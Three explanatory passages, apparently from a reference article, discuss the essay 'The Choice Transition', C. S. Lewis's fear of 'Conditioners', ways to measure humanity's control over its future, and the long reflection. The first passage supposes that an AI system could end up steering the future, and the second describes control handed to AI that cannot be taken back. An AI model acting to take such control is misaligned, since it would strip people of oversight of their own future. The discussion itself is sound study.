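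*The Choice Transition* also expresses much more confidence that somebody will end up steering the future than that humanity will. The one steering could be an AI system or a small group of people aided by AI. In the essay's online discussion, a reader points to a much older version of the idea in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), where C. S. Lewis feared that a small class of "Conditioners" would gain the power to shape all later generations. One of the essay's authors replies that Lewis influenced the writing, but that the transition doesn't require a ruling minority. The essay itself suggests that a liberal democracy with well-informed voters could make the transition.

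Measuring this baseline is hard because nobody has ever had the control in question. Researchers could track indirect signs, such as how accurate long-range forecasts are, how quickly governments reach agreements and how often they keep them. They could also list the decisions that people have handed to AI and can no longer take back. For example, a country that let AI systems own property might find it very hard to reverse that decision once those systems owned a large part of the economy.

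A baseline that includes the future also has to include people who are not yet alive. The present generation could use its control to fix its own values in place forever, which would leave its descendants with no control. Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity instead secure its safety and then spend a long time working out what to do with its future, a period they call the long reflection.
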